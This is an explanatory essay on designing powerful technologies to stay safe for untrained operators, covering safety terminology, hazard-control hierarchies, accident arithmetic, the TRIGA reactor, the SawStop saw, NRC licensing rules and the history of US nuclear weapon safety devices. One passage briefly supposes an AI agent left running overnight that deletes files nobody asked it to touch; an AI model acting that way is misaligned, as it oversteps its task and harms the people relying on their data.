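# Designing powerful technologies that stay safe for operators who do not understand them

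## What it means to be safe in untrained hands

Most people who operate powerful machines have little idea how they work. Lift passengers move a heavy cabin by pressing a button, and bystanders can use the defibrillators in railway stations to send an electric shock through a stranger's heart. Other machines, such as nuclear power stations, are operated only by specialists. The principles of safety engineering help to explain the difference. The main cases here are nuclear weapons and AI systems, where those principles are much harder to apply than they are in lifts.

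Here, an operator is the person who gives a device its commands, though some AI companies use the word for a business that deploys their model. A lay operator has no technical understanding of how the device works or how it fails. Intelligent people can be lay operators, as a heart surgeon is when she uses the hospital lift. The designer has to work out what the device must provide to make up for the operator's lack of understanding.

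### Foolproof, fail-safe, inherently safe

Reactor designers of the 1980s described their plans with terms such as "passive" and "inherently safe", usually without defining them and sometimes with conflicting definitions. *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), a glossary from the International Atomic Energy Agency, tried to clear this up. Every definition had to pass what the glossary called a sanity test, which was that nobody should be able to use it to call Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe based on what was known before the accidents there.

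The agency defines a foolproof device as one that stays safe "regardless of any faulty but well-intentioned human actions or inactions". It must stay safe when an operator pulls the wrong lever, and also when the operator freezes or wanders off. Because the definition covers only well-intentioned behavior, the device need not withstand a skilled saboteur.

Fail-safe describes what happens after a part fails. In a typical lift, a spring closes the brake and electric power holds it open, so the brake clamps shut when the power is cut. That lift is fail-safe against a power cut, but it may not be against a cracked guide rail. The agency accepted the term only for a stated failure, and only where that failure leads directly to a safe condition. A backup system that has to activate to make the situation safe does not qualify.

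Inherent safety follows from the materials or physics of a device and needs no added part to work. A plant with nothing combustible in it cannot burn, whatever else goes wrong during an accident. The IAEA treated this as absolute safety, free of any probability of failure, but always with respect to one named hazard. A whole power station would have to be free of radioactive fission products and the heat they give off, of any capacity for a runaway reaction, and of high temperatures, high pressures and energetic chemical reactions. The drafters thought this impossible at any practical size and advised against calling a whole power plant inherently safe. (TRIGA, a small research reactor whose fuel damps the reaction as it heats, comes closer than most.)

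Where a hazard remains, the designer falls back on engineered safety, which means added parts such as guards, locks and automatic shut-offs. These can be extremely reliable, but they can fail, and people can remove them. Some need no outside power or signal, which removes a few causes of failure but not others, such as structural breakage and deliberate tampering. The agency called safety "transparent" when it is easy to understand, especially for a layman, and observed that such safety normally comes from inherent characteristics and simple designs. For example, anyone can see why blunt scissors are safe, but a lay operator has to trust that an automatic shut-off will work.

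### Four routes to harm

A dangerous device can hurt people in four ways, and an ordinary car is enough to illustrate them.

- A malfunction with nobody acting: the car stands parked on a hill, a brake cable snaps, and the car rolls into the street.
- An operator's mistake: the driver means to brake and presses the accelerator.
- Use by an unauthorised person: a twelve-year-old takes the keys from the hall table and drives off.
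- Authorised misuse: the owner runs the engine in a closed garage to keep warm, unaware that the exhaust can kill. Or the owner knows exactly what a car does to a pedestrian and drives at one.

In a mistake, the operator gives a command he did not intend, while in authorised misuse he intends the command and is allowed to give it. A driver who hits the wrong pedal has made a mistake, and a better pedal layout would help him. A man who runs his own car in a closed garage is doing what he meant to do, and the exhaust kills him even though every part of the car works. Better brakes, pedals or locks would not prevent his death.

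A car that is foolproof in the IAEA's sense would protect both of these men, because both mean well, but it would not have to protect the pedestrian from a murderous driver. Machine designers draw a similar boundary. They plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which their standards define as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable behaviour. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the main international standard, gives examples: lapses of concentration, taking the path of least resistance, pressure to keep the machine running, the behaviour of children, and untrained operators who switch off a safety function by accident. Designers must also consider cyber threats that affect safety, but the assessment otherwise excludes misuse that is illegal or not readily predictable. Designers of a bread slicer can reasonably leave such misuse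 to locks, courts and police, but for a device that could destroy a city, that would leave out much of the problem.

The draft is not in force. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, reports that the second version failed its vote. *Safety of machinery* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN, shows a newer version that was open for comment until 14 September 2026.

The four routes also apply to software, but explaining how requires three terms. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers usually train it further to answer requests in writing. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as running programs, sending messages or changing files. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves intend.

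If an agent left running overnight deletes files that nobody asked it to touch, that is a malfunction with no human action involved. The ISO draft lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI among the causes of malfunction, along with software errors and power supply disturbances. If the agent deletes the same files because its operator, not knowing what they were for, told it to, that is authorised misuse, as with the man in the garage. The agent can do this damage while following its orders faithfully, so obedience alone does not make it safe for a lay operator.

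### Why instructions come last

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard first, then guard against what remains, then warn and train. ISO 12100, the international standard for machine design, which Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) adopts unchanged, turns this order into a three-step procedure. The designer begins by setting out who will use the machine, how they will use it, and what training they can be expected to have. The possible users include the general public. For each hazard, the designer then tries inherently safe design, adds guards and protective devices if that is not enough, and describes any remaining risk in the instructions. After every step, the designer estimates the risk again and checks that the remedy has not created a new hazard. The procedure is based on the assumption that a hazard on a machine will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody does anything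 about it.

(The standard's "inherently safe design" is a looser idea than the IAEA's. It includes changes that merely reduce a risk, provided they do so without a guard or protective device.)

The US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012) divides the same order into five ranks. For an office paper shredder, the first and best option is a slot too narrow for fingers, which removes the hazard to them. If that is impracticable, the designer can alter the machine to make injuries rarer or milder, perhaps with a motor so weak that it stalls on anything thicker than paper. The third rank is an added safety device, such as a sensor that stops the blades at a touch, and the fourth is a warning device, such as a buzzer that sounds when a hand comes near. The last rank includes a "keep fingers out" sticker, procedures, training and protective gloves.

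This order is based mostly on experience. ISO (2003), an earlier edition of the machinery standard, explained that measures inherent in a machine's design tend to stay effective, whereas even well-designed guards can fail or be bypassed, and people may not follow instructions. Operators often have a reason to bypass a guard, because it slows the work, is awkward to use or blocks a task they need to finish. Under the 2025 draft, designers are to estimate this incentive in advance and allow for skill and training being less reliable than proven technical measures.

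Instructions also do nothing until somebody acts on them. The Department of Defense's scale of probabilities reflects this. The lowest level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist, and training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard there. Where a mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, the department advises against relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone.

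The last rank is even weaker for a lay operator. A lay operator can follow "keep fingers out" without understanding the shredder, but following "do not exceed the safe load in high wind" requires recognising when it applies, which a lay operator cannot do. The designer therefore has to rely mainly on the upper ranks, which deal with the hazard itself and the guards around it.

This answer is hard to apply to devices that need their hazard to work. Under the standards, designers should remove a hazard where practicable. But a kitchen knife that cannot cut flesh cannot cut meat either, and a warhead that could never explode would be safe but useless as a weapon.

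### The arithmetic of repeated use

Handing a device to the public also multiplies the number of times anyone uses it, and small risks add up faster than intuition suggests. Let p be the chance of a serious mistake in one use. The chance of getting through that use unharmed is 1 − p. If the uses are independent and p stays the same, the chance of getting through N of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one serious mistake is

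1 − (1 − p)^N.

The expected number of mistakes is N × p. The figures below are for p = 1 in 10,000, which would be a good record for most human activities.

| Uses (N) | Chance of at least one serious mistake | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | indistinguishable from 100% | 100 |

If each use carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident, the probability of at least one accident passes one half at about 6,900 uses. At a million uses, a careful designer should plan for about a hundred accidents. The Department of Defense makes the same point by describing each level of probability for both a single item and a fleet. A mishap "likely to occur sometime" in the life of a single item "will occur several times" across a fleet.

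Both assumptions behind the formula may not hold. Uses are often not independent. If every copy of a device shares a flaw, a single event may trigger it in all of them at once. The expected number of failures over a million uses is still a hundred, but they may all happen in one afternoon, after years in which the device seemed safe because nothing had gone wrong.

The chance of an accident per use, p, can also change over time. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, an essay on AI safety, argues that designers face a risk once and users face it at every use. One reader commented that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries and can keep falling. If p starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves after every 10,000 uses, the expected number of accidents in each successive 10,000 uses is 1, then a half, then a quarter, and the expected total never exceeds 2 however long people use the device.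 But rates fall because somebody learns how the accidents happen. Lay operators are badly placed to learn this, so most of the improvement would have to come from designers who study the accidents and change the device.

The formula can also be used to find the highest error rate that meets a designer's safety target. To keep the chance of a serious mistake below 1% over a million uses, p has to be about 1 in 100 million. Trials can hardly establish a rate that low, because testers would need about 300 million uses without a serious mistake to show with 95% confidence that p is no higher. A device with p at 1 in 10,000 still has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 uses without a serious mistake, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of safety. Under ISO 12100, designers should not presume that a risk is low because there have been no past accidents.

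How small p needs to be depends on how much harm one mistake can do. A hundred cut fingers in a million uses of a shredder might be tolerable, but a hundred nuclear explosions would not be. The usual tools for rating severity are of limited help with the worst accidents. The most severe category in the Department of Defense's table, "catastrophic", starts at a single death or a loss of 10 million dollars, so it includes both a fatal forklift accident and the loss of a city.

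## Making the accident physically impossible

Some machines remain hazardous but cannot have one particular accident, whatever the operator does. The best-known example is a small nuclear reactor that physicists designed in California in the 1950s.

### A reactor for schoolchildren

Until 1955 nearly everything about reactors was secret. That year an international conference in Geneva opened up the field, and Frederic de Hoffmann, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, came home wanting to build reactors commercially. He started General Atomic (now General Atomics) in San Diego and opened it in the summer of 1956 with a three-month workshop. Edward Teller, already famous for his work on the hydrogen bomb, led the group that worked on reactor safety. The group included Freeman Dyson, a theoretical physicist who by his own account knew nothing about reactors when he arrived.

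In *Building a safe reactor at General Atomics*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1998, Dyson recalled that Teller defined a safe reactor as one where "you could let a crowd of school children into the control room" and they could do no harm. An encyclopedia article on Academic.ru, citing Teller's memoirs, credits de Hoffmann with a similar remark, but about a reactor "safe even in the hands of a young graduate student". Both versions were recalled decades later, so the exact words are uncertain.

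The difference would matter to a designer, because a physics graduate student has some idea of what not to touch, while schoolchildren are lay operators. Dyson's version also puts the children in the control room, where they can press any button but can't reach the fuel.

### How hot fuel slows the reaction

A reactor runs on a chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases heat and two or three more neutrons, and some of those split other nuclei. Slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium than fast ones, so designers add a moderator, a material whose light atoms, such as hydrogen, slow the neutrons that collide with them. Operators control the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. If someone pulls the rods out too far, each generation of neutrons is larger than the one before and the power climbs.

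In many research reactors, the water around the fuel is the moderator. If the power shoots up in a fraction of a second, the fuel gets hot but the water has no time to warm. Neutrons coming back from the cold water are still slow, so they keep splitting uranium, and the reactor can blow itself apart. Dyson's remedy was to put some of the moderator inside the fuel, as he explained in Web of Stories' *How the warm neutron principle works*. The resulting reactor is called TRIGA (Training, Research, Isotopes, General Atomics). Its fuel is a solid mixture of uranium and zirconium hydride, a metal compound that contains hydrogen. According to a guest post at Scientific American, about half of the hydrogen is in the fuel and half is in the water.

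A surge in a TRIGA goes like this:

1. Someone pulls the control rods out, and fission heats the uranium.
2. The hydrogen mixed in with the uranium heats up within about a microsecond.
3. Neutrons passing through the fuel collide with hot, vibrating hydrogen and pick up speed.
4. These faster neutrons are less likely to split uranium. More of them escape into the surrounding water, which is still cold and absorbs them.
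5. Each generation of neutrons now causes fewer fissions than the last, and the power falls.

No sensor has to notice the surge, and no part has to move. Engineers call this property a prompt negative temperature coefficient: hotter fuel means a weaker reaction, with no delay. An operator cannot switch it off, because it is a property of the fuel itself. (Dyson's comparison makes other reactors look a little worse than they are. The fuel in most power stations also has a prompt brake, because the commonest form of uranium absorbs more neutrons as it heats.)

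General Atomic tested the idea in front of an audience. The physicist Niels Bohr pressed a button, and compressed air threw the control rods out of the core. Dyson told Web of Stories that the power reached 1,000 megawatts within a millisecond, about the output of a large power station, and that the reactor shut itself down within two milliseconds. Nobody in the crowd was hurt. Dyson was speaking some forty years later, and his figure of 1 megawatt for the reactor's normal power is too high. General Atomics' *TRIGA® Advantages* gives 10 kilowatts for the prototype of May 1958 and 250 kilowatts soon afterwards. But the prototype did pulse to over 1,000 megawatts and recover within milliseconds, according to the company. Many TRIGAs now pulse on purpose, and specialised versions routinely reach 22,000 megawatts.

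### One surge, worked through

Physicists estimate how much the fuel heats up in such a surge with the Fuchs–Nordheim formula:

ΔT = 2(ρ − β)/α

- ΔT is the average rise in fuel temperature, in °C.
- ρ, the reactivity, measures the surplus of neutrons from one generation to the next. Here it means the surplus at the moment the rods come out. At ρ = 0 the power is steady.
- β is the share of neutrons that emerge late, typically seconds after the fission. While ρ is below β, the chain reaction has to wait for these late neutrons, so the power rises slowly enough for people to manage. Above β it grows without them, in milliseconds.
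- α is the reactivity lost for each degree the fuel warms.

Round figures typical of TRIGA fuel are ρ = 0.014, β = 0.007 and α = 0.0001 per °C. The surplus above β is 0.007. Each degree of warming removes 0.0001 of it, so the surplus is gone after 70 degrees. Power peaks at that point, and the fuel keeps heating while the power falls. The fall mirrors the rise and adds another 70 degrees, for a total rise of 140 °C.

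The factor of 2 comes from two equations. Let T be the temperature rise so far, P the power, C the heat capacity of the fuel and ℓ the average lifetime of a neutron. Then

dP/dt = (ρ − β − αT)P/ℓ and dT/dt = P/C,

where the second equation assumes that no heat escapes from the fuel during the surge. Dividing one by the other and integrating from almost zero power gives

P = (C/ℓ)[(ρ − β)T − αT²/2].

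The power returns to zero when T = 2(ρ − β)/α. It peaks at C(ρ − β)²/(2αℓ), so doubling the surplus, ρ − β, quadruples the peak power but only doubles the heating. This is why a peak of 1,000 megawatts can be harmless. Ten milliseconds at that level would release 10 million joules across the whole core, roughly the heat from burning a third of a litre of petrol.

The 140 °C rise is calculated, not measured. The peak powers that General Atomics publishes can't confirm it on their own, because converting them to temperatures also requires C and ℓ for that core. The formula ignores the late neutrons and any change in α as the fuel warms, and it gives only an average, though some parts of the core get much hotter. Still, the margin looks comfortable. Fuel that starts at 20 °C would end at about 160 °C on average, and General Atomics says the steel or alloy casing around the fuel withstands up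 to 950 °C. The aluminium casing on a common rival type of fuel melts at around 650 °C.

The reactor also keeps running after the surge until someone or something puts the rods back. In this example, 140 degrees of warming cancels exactly 0.014 of reactivity, which brings ρ to zero and lets the chain reaction continue at a steady rate. Dyson remembered the reactor settling at its ordinary power after the surge.

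### What the fuel does not protect against

TRIGA's inherent safety protects only against a sudden power surge. According to a training page hosted by the IAEA, the temperature coefficient acts independently of any external controls when someone adds reactivity by accident.

One of them is loading the core wrongly. The fuel's physics fixes α, but the people who load the core determine how large ρ can get. Suppose, for illustration, that the hottest fuel warms three times as much as the average, and that no part of the core should exceed 950 °C. Starting from 20 °C, the average rise must then stay below 310 °C, and the formula gives a largest safe ρ of 0.0225, only about 1.6 times the value in the worked example. A core with too much fuel, or with rods that hold back too much reactivity, could exceed that limit. The reactor is therefore safe for schoolchildren to operate only if someone competent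 has loaded the core.

The Code of Federal Regulations (1987), the collection of US federal rules, allows a student to work the controls of a research or training reactor without a licence as part of a course, provided a licensed operator is present and in charge. A licensed senior operator must supervise any unlicensed person who loads or unloads fuel. At Reed College in Oregon, undergraduates run a TRIGA reactor. Crease's *Reed College* describes a group of visiting high-school girls looking down at its core through the water.

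The pool water is there partly to shield the people looking through it. Used fuel is intensely radioactive, and a temperature coefficient does not protect someone who lifts a rod out of the pool or prevent theft. The Scientific American post describes TRIGAs as safe enough to be "proliferation resistant", but whether stolen fuel would be useful for a bomb depends mainly on how enriched the uranium is, which has nothing to do with the warm-neutron effect. General Atomics had to develop low-enriched fuel for its higher-power models separately, in the 1980s, according to its *TRIGA® History*.

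Size is the biggest limit. The largest TRIGA runs steadily at 16 megawatts, while a large power station produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat. After a reactor shuts down, the decay of radioactive fragments in its fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7% of the power it was running at. For a 250-kilowatt TRIGA, that is around 16 kilowatts, about as much as five or six electric kettles, released into a large pool of water. For the power station, it is around 200 megawatts, enough to melt the core if cooling fails. The warm-neutron effect cannot reduce this heat because it doesn't come from the chain reaction. A power station also needs its coolant far hotter than an open pool can get, which requires high pressure in a water-cooled plant.

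Some people are trying to scale the fuel up anyway. Hackaday's *University Of Utah's TRIGA Research Reactor Set To Produce Electricity* describes a generator, developed for the university's reactor by the startup Elemental Nuclear, that would produce 2 to 3 kilowatts of electricity. The startup appears to want to use TRIGA fuel in microreactors cooled by liquid sodium. But in Dyson's explanation, the cold water helps a surge die down by absorbing neutrons that escape from the fuel. Without the water, the designers would have to show again that a surge dies down by itself.

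TRIGA's operating history is only limited evidence that the design is safe. General Atomics, which makes the reactors, counts 66 of them in 24 countries and claims an "unblemished safety record". If each had run for 30 years, together they would have about 2,000 years of operation. A clean record of that length shows, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of a serious accident is below about 1 in 660 per reactor per year. People have also set off the dangerous event on purpose many times and watched it stop, which is better evidence than the operating history.

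### A saw that stops when it touches skin

In most machines, no physical effect prevents accidents the way warm neutrons do. A table saw has a circular blade sticking up through a flat table, and any steel blade that can cut oak can also cut fingers. The company SawStop added a brake. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood hardly affects it, but a human body conducts electricity, so a touch changes the signal. Electronics detect the change and release a spring, which drives an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops within about five milliseconds and drops below the table.

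Like the reactor, the saw reacts faster than any person could, and its user does not need to know how. How badly the user is hurt depends on how fast the hand was moving. In five milliseconds, a hand feeding wood at 30 centimetres a second moves 1.5 millimetres and gets a nick, but a hand that slips forward at 3 metres a second moves 15 millimetres and could be seriously wounded. The brake also does not protect against kickback, when the blade catches a piece of wood and throws it at the operator.

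The saw also has a bypass mode, because aluminium and very wet wood conduct electricity and can set off the brake. A false alarm uses up the brake cartridge and usually ruins the blade, so an operator with a stack of damp timber has good reason to turn the protection off. To limit the risk, SawStop made the bypass require a deliberate action and end when the saw stops. The saw will not start if it detects certain faults in its brake. But while the bypass is on, the saw works like an ordinary table saw. By contrast, an operator cannot turn off a TRIGA's protection without replacing the fuel.

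The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has estimated that contact with table-saw blades sends around 30,000 Americans a year to emergency departments. But judging how well the brake works would require injury rates for saws with and without it, used by similar people for similar work, and a count of injuries that happened in bypass mode.

### When the licence depends on the design

The saw's protection comes from added parts and the reactor's from its fuel, but neither relies on a person to notice the danger and react in time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes between plants on this basis in Part 53, its new rules for commercial nuclear plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), an industry group, says the rules were published on 30 March 2026 and took effect on 29 April. Companies can choose whether to apply under Part 53, which does not cover university research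 reactors.

Part 53 has two classes of plant. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can deal with accidents without human help, and every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". To qualify for the self-reliant class, a company must show the NRC that its plant meets five criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026). The plant must meet its safety limits without anyone acting to contain an accident. The risk assessment must confirm this, and so must a separate analysis of which jobs fall to people and which to machines. No credible human error, whether a wrong action or a failure to act, can be able to disable the safety features, and they must not need a person to take over when equipment breaks. Finally, the plant must not need important human actions even as a backup layer of defence.

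The criterion on human error is close to the IAEA's definition of foolproof, which also covers both actions and inactions. A company can meet it without anything like TRIGA fuel, because engineered protections against human failures qualify as well as inherent characteristics. A very good brake can therefore count for as much as a law of physics, provided the operator cannot disable it by mistake, so a saw with a bypass switch would presumably have trouble meeting the criterion.

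The classes lead to different licences, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (2026). The details below also come from the NRC's replies to public comments on the rule and the full text of Part 53, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

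| | Self-reliant plant | Interaction-dependent plant |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to work the controls | A general licence for anyone the plant employs in the job | An individual licence from the NRC, valid for six years |
| Training and first examination | Required | Required |
| Full re-examination | At an interval in the plant's approved programme | At least every 24 months |
| Radiation protection, security and emergency plan | Required | Required |

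A general licence comes with strict conditions. The NRC has to approve the training programme before the plant uses it. Trainees practise on the real controls or on a realistic simulator, and anyone who fails a re-examination has to stop operating until they pass. They must be able to read the plant's data, judge an emergency and shut the reactor down. The licence lapses when the person leaves the job, and the NRC can suspend it for misconduct. In its replies to comments, the NRC (2026) treats these operators as equivalent to senior operators at other plants, because they too can direct their colleagues' work.

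Even when a company has shown that a plant's safety does not depend on its operators, the NRC does not let lay operators run it. The main change is that the NRC stops licensing each operator individually and relies on a training programme it has approved. It still has good reasons to want trained people. They carry out maintenance, keep radioactive releases within limits and call the authorities when something goes wrong, and the analysis showing that no human action is needed could be wrong. The rule addresses sabotage and theft separately from human error, through guards, background checks and computer security.

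The NRC may go further with very small reactors. In 2026 it proposed another set of rules, Part 57, which Power Magazine reports would open the way to remote and autonomous operation and could let one licensed operator oversee a whole fleet. Section headings in the Federal Register (2026) show that the proposal keeps general licences, along with separate licensing for "operator-dependent facilities". One person can reasonably oversee many identical reactors if each can stay safe without intervention, but if they all share a flaw, that person may have to deal with all of them at once.

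## Building a warhead that fires only on a deliberate command

Unlike a TRIGA, a nuclear warhead has to keep its main hazard, the ability to explode. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, describe their task as "always/never". *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) explains that the weapon must always work if the president authorises it and never work otherwise. These requirements can conflict because any switch added to prevent an accidental explosion can itself break and leave a dud, as Weaver points out in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*.

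### Bombs that experts put together by hand

The first atomic bombs were safe most of the time because they were kept in pieces. Crews assembled the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs on the Pacific island of Tinian shortly before use. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes a green plug that kept the firing circuits safe after assembly until someone replaced it with a red one.

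In the bombs that followed, the nuclear material sat in a removable capsule, which the crew usually inserted in the bomb bay during the flight. Without the capsule, the bomb was inherently safe against a nuclear explosion, though an accident could still set off the conventional explosive. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls this design the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety, because the weapon did not physically exist until someone assembled it. When a bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, there was no danger of a nuclear explosion.

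Getting such a weapon ready took time and skill. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls doing it as a US Army officer in 1952 and 1953. The batteries needed charging from an outside supply and lasted less than a month once installed. Technicians assembled and tested the components, installed the detonators and ran a final electrical check. Finally, they inserted the capsule and swapped the green plug for the red. Most of the technicians and their instructors were engineering graduates, and the instructors made a game of wiring difficult faults into practice weapons for the technicians to find.

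The procedure could go wrong despite their skill. In one simulated final check, a technician saw a reading that he thought meant battery power had arrived too early. He pulled out the red plug to make the weapon safe, which a lay operator probably would not have done, and the detonators fired. Removing the plug had cut off a voltage that was holding back a vacuum tube in the firing circuit. The practice weapon contained no live explosive, but a real one would have killed everyone in the bunker.

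### The wooden bomb

In June 1954 George Edwards, a consultant from Bell Laboratories, gave Sandia a report on how long it took to prepare a stored weapon. Around the same time, according to Sandia National Laboratories' timeline *1950s*, Sandia analysts Sheldon Dike and Walter Wood proposed a "wooden bomb". Like a piece of wood, it would sit in storage for years with little maintenance and then need almost no preparation for use.

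The thermal battery, a pack of dry chemicals that stays inert until an electrical pulse heats it, helped make this possible. It can be stored almost indefinitely. The other big change was to seal the nuclear material inside the explosive at the factory. The first sealed warhead, the W25, went into production in 1957. Wolfgang (2012) writes in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that sealed weapons exposed workers to less radiation, spared crews the risky job of inserting a capsule in mid-air, and could go on long-range missiles, where nobody could insert one.

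The wooden bomb moved most of the expertise from the crew to the factory, so a bomber crew no longer needed anyone who could diagnose a firing circuit. But sealing the weapon removed its inherent safety, because it now always contained everything it needed to explode. Its safety depended instead on engineered parts, chiefly a "ready/safe" switch. In many designs, a small motor running on the aircraft's 28-volt supply closed the switch when a crew member operated a control. Other devices sensed acceleration or air pressure and closed only when the weapon seemed to be on its way to a target.

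Sandia's managers were slow to see how much now depended on the switch. Stevens recalls that engineer Del Olson's high-voltage safety switch ran into production problems in the mid-1950s. A vice president made clear to Olson that a delay was unacceptable, which Stevens took as a willingness to give up some safety to stay on schedule. Olson and his colleagues fixed the switch in time.

### How close Goldsboro came

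On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from the aircraft as it broke up. One bomb broke apart on impact, while the other came down by parachute with little damage. The Pentagon's public summary, which Donnell reproduces, states that no explosion occurred, without elaborating.

Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, wrote a much more alarming account in 1969. It was secret until the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it through a freedom-of-information request, and the *Guardian* published it in 2013. As Weaver retells it, the bomb with the parachute had four safety mechanisms, and the breakup and the fall damaged or activated three. The fourth, a ready/safe switch still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives. Jones complained that only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage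 switch" had prevented a major catastrophe.

People who accept all of these facts can still disagree about how close the bomb came. A designer could say that it had several barriers so that at least one would survive an accident, and one did. Military spokesmen of the period were even more confident, and one statement described an accidental nuclear explosion as "essentially impossible".

People disagree mostly about how reliable the last switch was. Jones noted several cases in which shorted wires or human error had left it closed on a weapon in flight. If that happened on 1 flight in 1,000 (a figure chosen for illustration), the chance that the switch would have failed to stop the Goldsboro bomb was also roughly 1 in 1,000, which is far too high for a hydrogen bomb.

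An incident the following year supports Jones. At an overseas base, crews unloaded four bombs from an aircraft and found their high-voltage safety switches in the armed position. According to Stevens, it took seven months to find the cause, a loose nut in one of the aircraft's junction boxes. The nut had connected a disused radar-heating circuit to an arming line. The bombs and their switches were different from those at Goldsboro, but the motor-driven switch at Goldsboro was vulnerable to the same kind of stray current.

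Stevens also connects the accident to an argument inside Sandia in 1955. One group leader, Don Cotter, wanted both a low-voltage and a high-voltage safety switch in each weapon. Another, Lee Hollingsworth, thought the low-voltage switch was enough. Neither persuaded the other, so both designs went into the stockpile. The bombs that fell at Goldsboro were Mark 39s, from Hollingsworth's group.

### From accidents to a numerical limit

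In December 1964, a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and caught fire with five nuclear weapons aboard. The weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, a change that Wolfgang says their designers had not anticipated.

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosive in two bombs went off on impact with the ground and scattered radioactive material. Searchers recovered the third bomb on land and the fourth from the sea in April, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. A day later, the United States stopped keeping bombers loaded with nuclear weapons in the air around the clock.

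Designers guard against crashes like Palomares with one-point safety. A nuclear explosion needs the conventional explosive to squeeze the nuclear material evenly from all sides. In a one-point-safe weapon, a blast that starts at a single point has less than a 1 in a million chance of causing a nuclear explosion. One-point safety does not help if stray current reaches the firing circuit, because the circuit sets off the explosive as designed.

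In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that passed military requirements to the weapon builders, set numerical limits for such accidents. In Wolfgang's restatement, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of 4 lb (1.8 kg) of TNT must not exceed:

- 1 in 10^9 per warhead lifetime in normal storage and operation
- 1 in 10^6 per warhead for each accident or exposure to abnormal conditions

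Both limits apply before the warhead receives its "prearm" signal, which indicates that launch or release is intended. Conditions count as normal if the military expects the weapon to work in them. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, the weapon only has to stay safe.

Before the Walske criteria, agencies calculated the risk of accidental detonation in incompatible ways. Some lowered their estimates because accidents were unlikely and others did not, and it was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, or a year or a weapon's lifetime. Walske's limit for accidents assumes that the accident has already happened, so the air force cannot meet it by flying carefully.

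If 30,000 warheads each had the maximum allowed risk of 1 in 10^9, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere in the stockpile would be about 3 in 100,000 over their lifetimes. The United States had 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had involved one warhead with a 1 in 10^6 chance of a nuclear explosion, together they would have added about another 3 in 100,000. An early Pentagon study suggested a far more lenient limit for atomic bombs of 1 in 125 per year, because it assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters.

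Sandia set up a safety department in 1968, which soon found that nobody could show whether existing weapons met the limits. There had been too few accidents for useful statistics. Engineers had instead assumed, for example, that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. In tests, however, charred circuit boards formed new connections, and some short circuits caused further faults. The department filled a room with burned boards to show managers and visiting officials. Plummer and Greenwood describe the basic error as relying on the accident itself to create a safety device out of charred insulation or melted solder.

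### Following a firing signal, and then a fire

Sandia's answer, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, has three principles.

Isolation means surrounding the parts needed for a nuclear explosion with a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy. For the weapon to work, the barrier needs a gate, called a stronglink. This rugged mechanical switch blocks energy until it receives the right signal.

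Incompatibility means choosing a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. The old 28-volt supply was a poor choice because the aircraft was full of wires carrying it. Devices that sensed a fall were also a poor choice, since a bomb falls in much the same way whether the crew drops it or the aircraft breaks up.

Inoperability deals with accidents that no barrier can survive. Designers make at least one essential part, called the weaklink, fail permanently before the barrier does.

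Plummer and Greenwood's account of the first generation of this hardware shows how the parts work together in intended use:

1. A crew member operates a control, which sends the signal of human intent.
2. If every part of that signal is correct, the first stronglink closes its electrical contacts.
3. A second stronglink, of a different type, needs a different signal, which comes from the weapon being on its intended trajectory.
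4. Electricity can now pass through the barrier and charge a capacitor, a component that stores electrical energy.
5. The capacitor releases its energy into the detonators.

Suppose a truck carrying the warhead crashes into a power line. Stray voltage reaches the stronglinks, but it does not match the signals that close their contacts, so the contacts stay open. The capacitor still works, but no power reaches it.

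If the fuel then catches fire, the stronglinks will eventually get too hot to be reliable. By then the capacitor should have failed, because it contains materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares this "thermal race" to one between an ice-cream bar and a steel padlock. Once the capacitor has failed, the stronglinks can fail without making a nuclear explosion possible.

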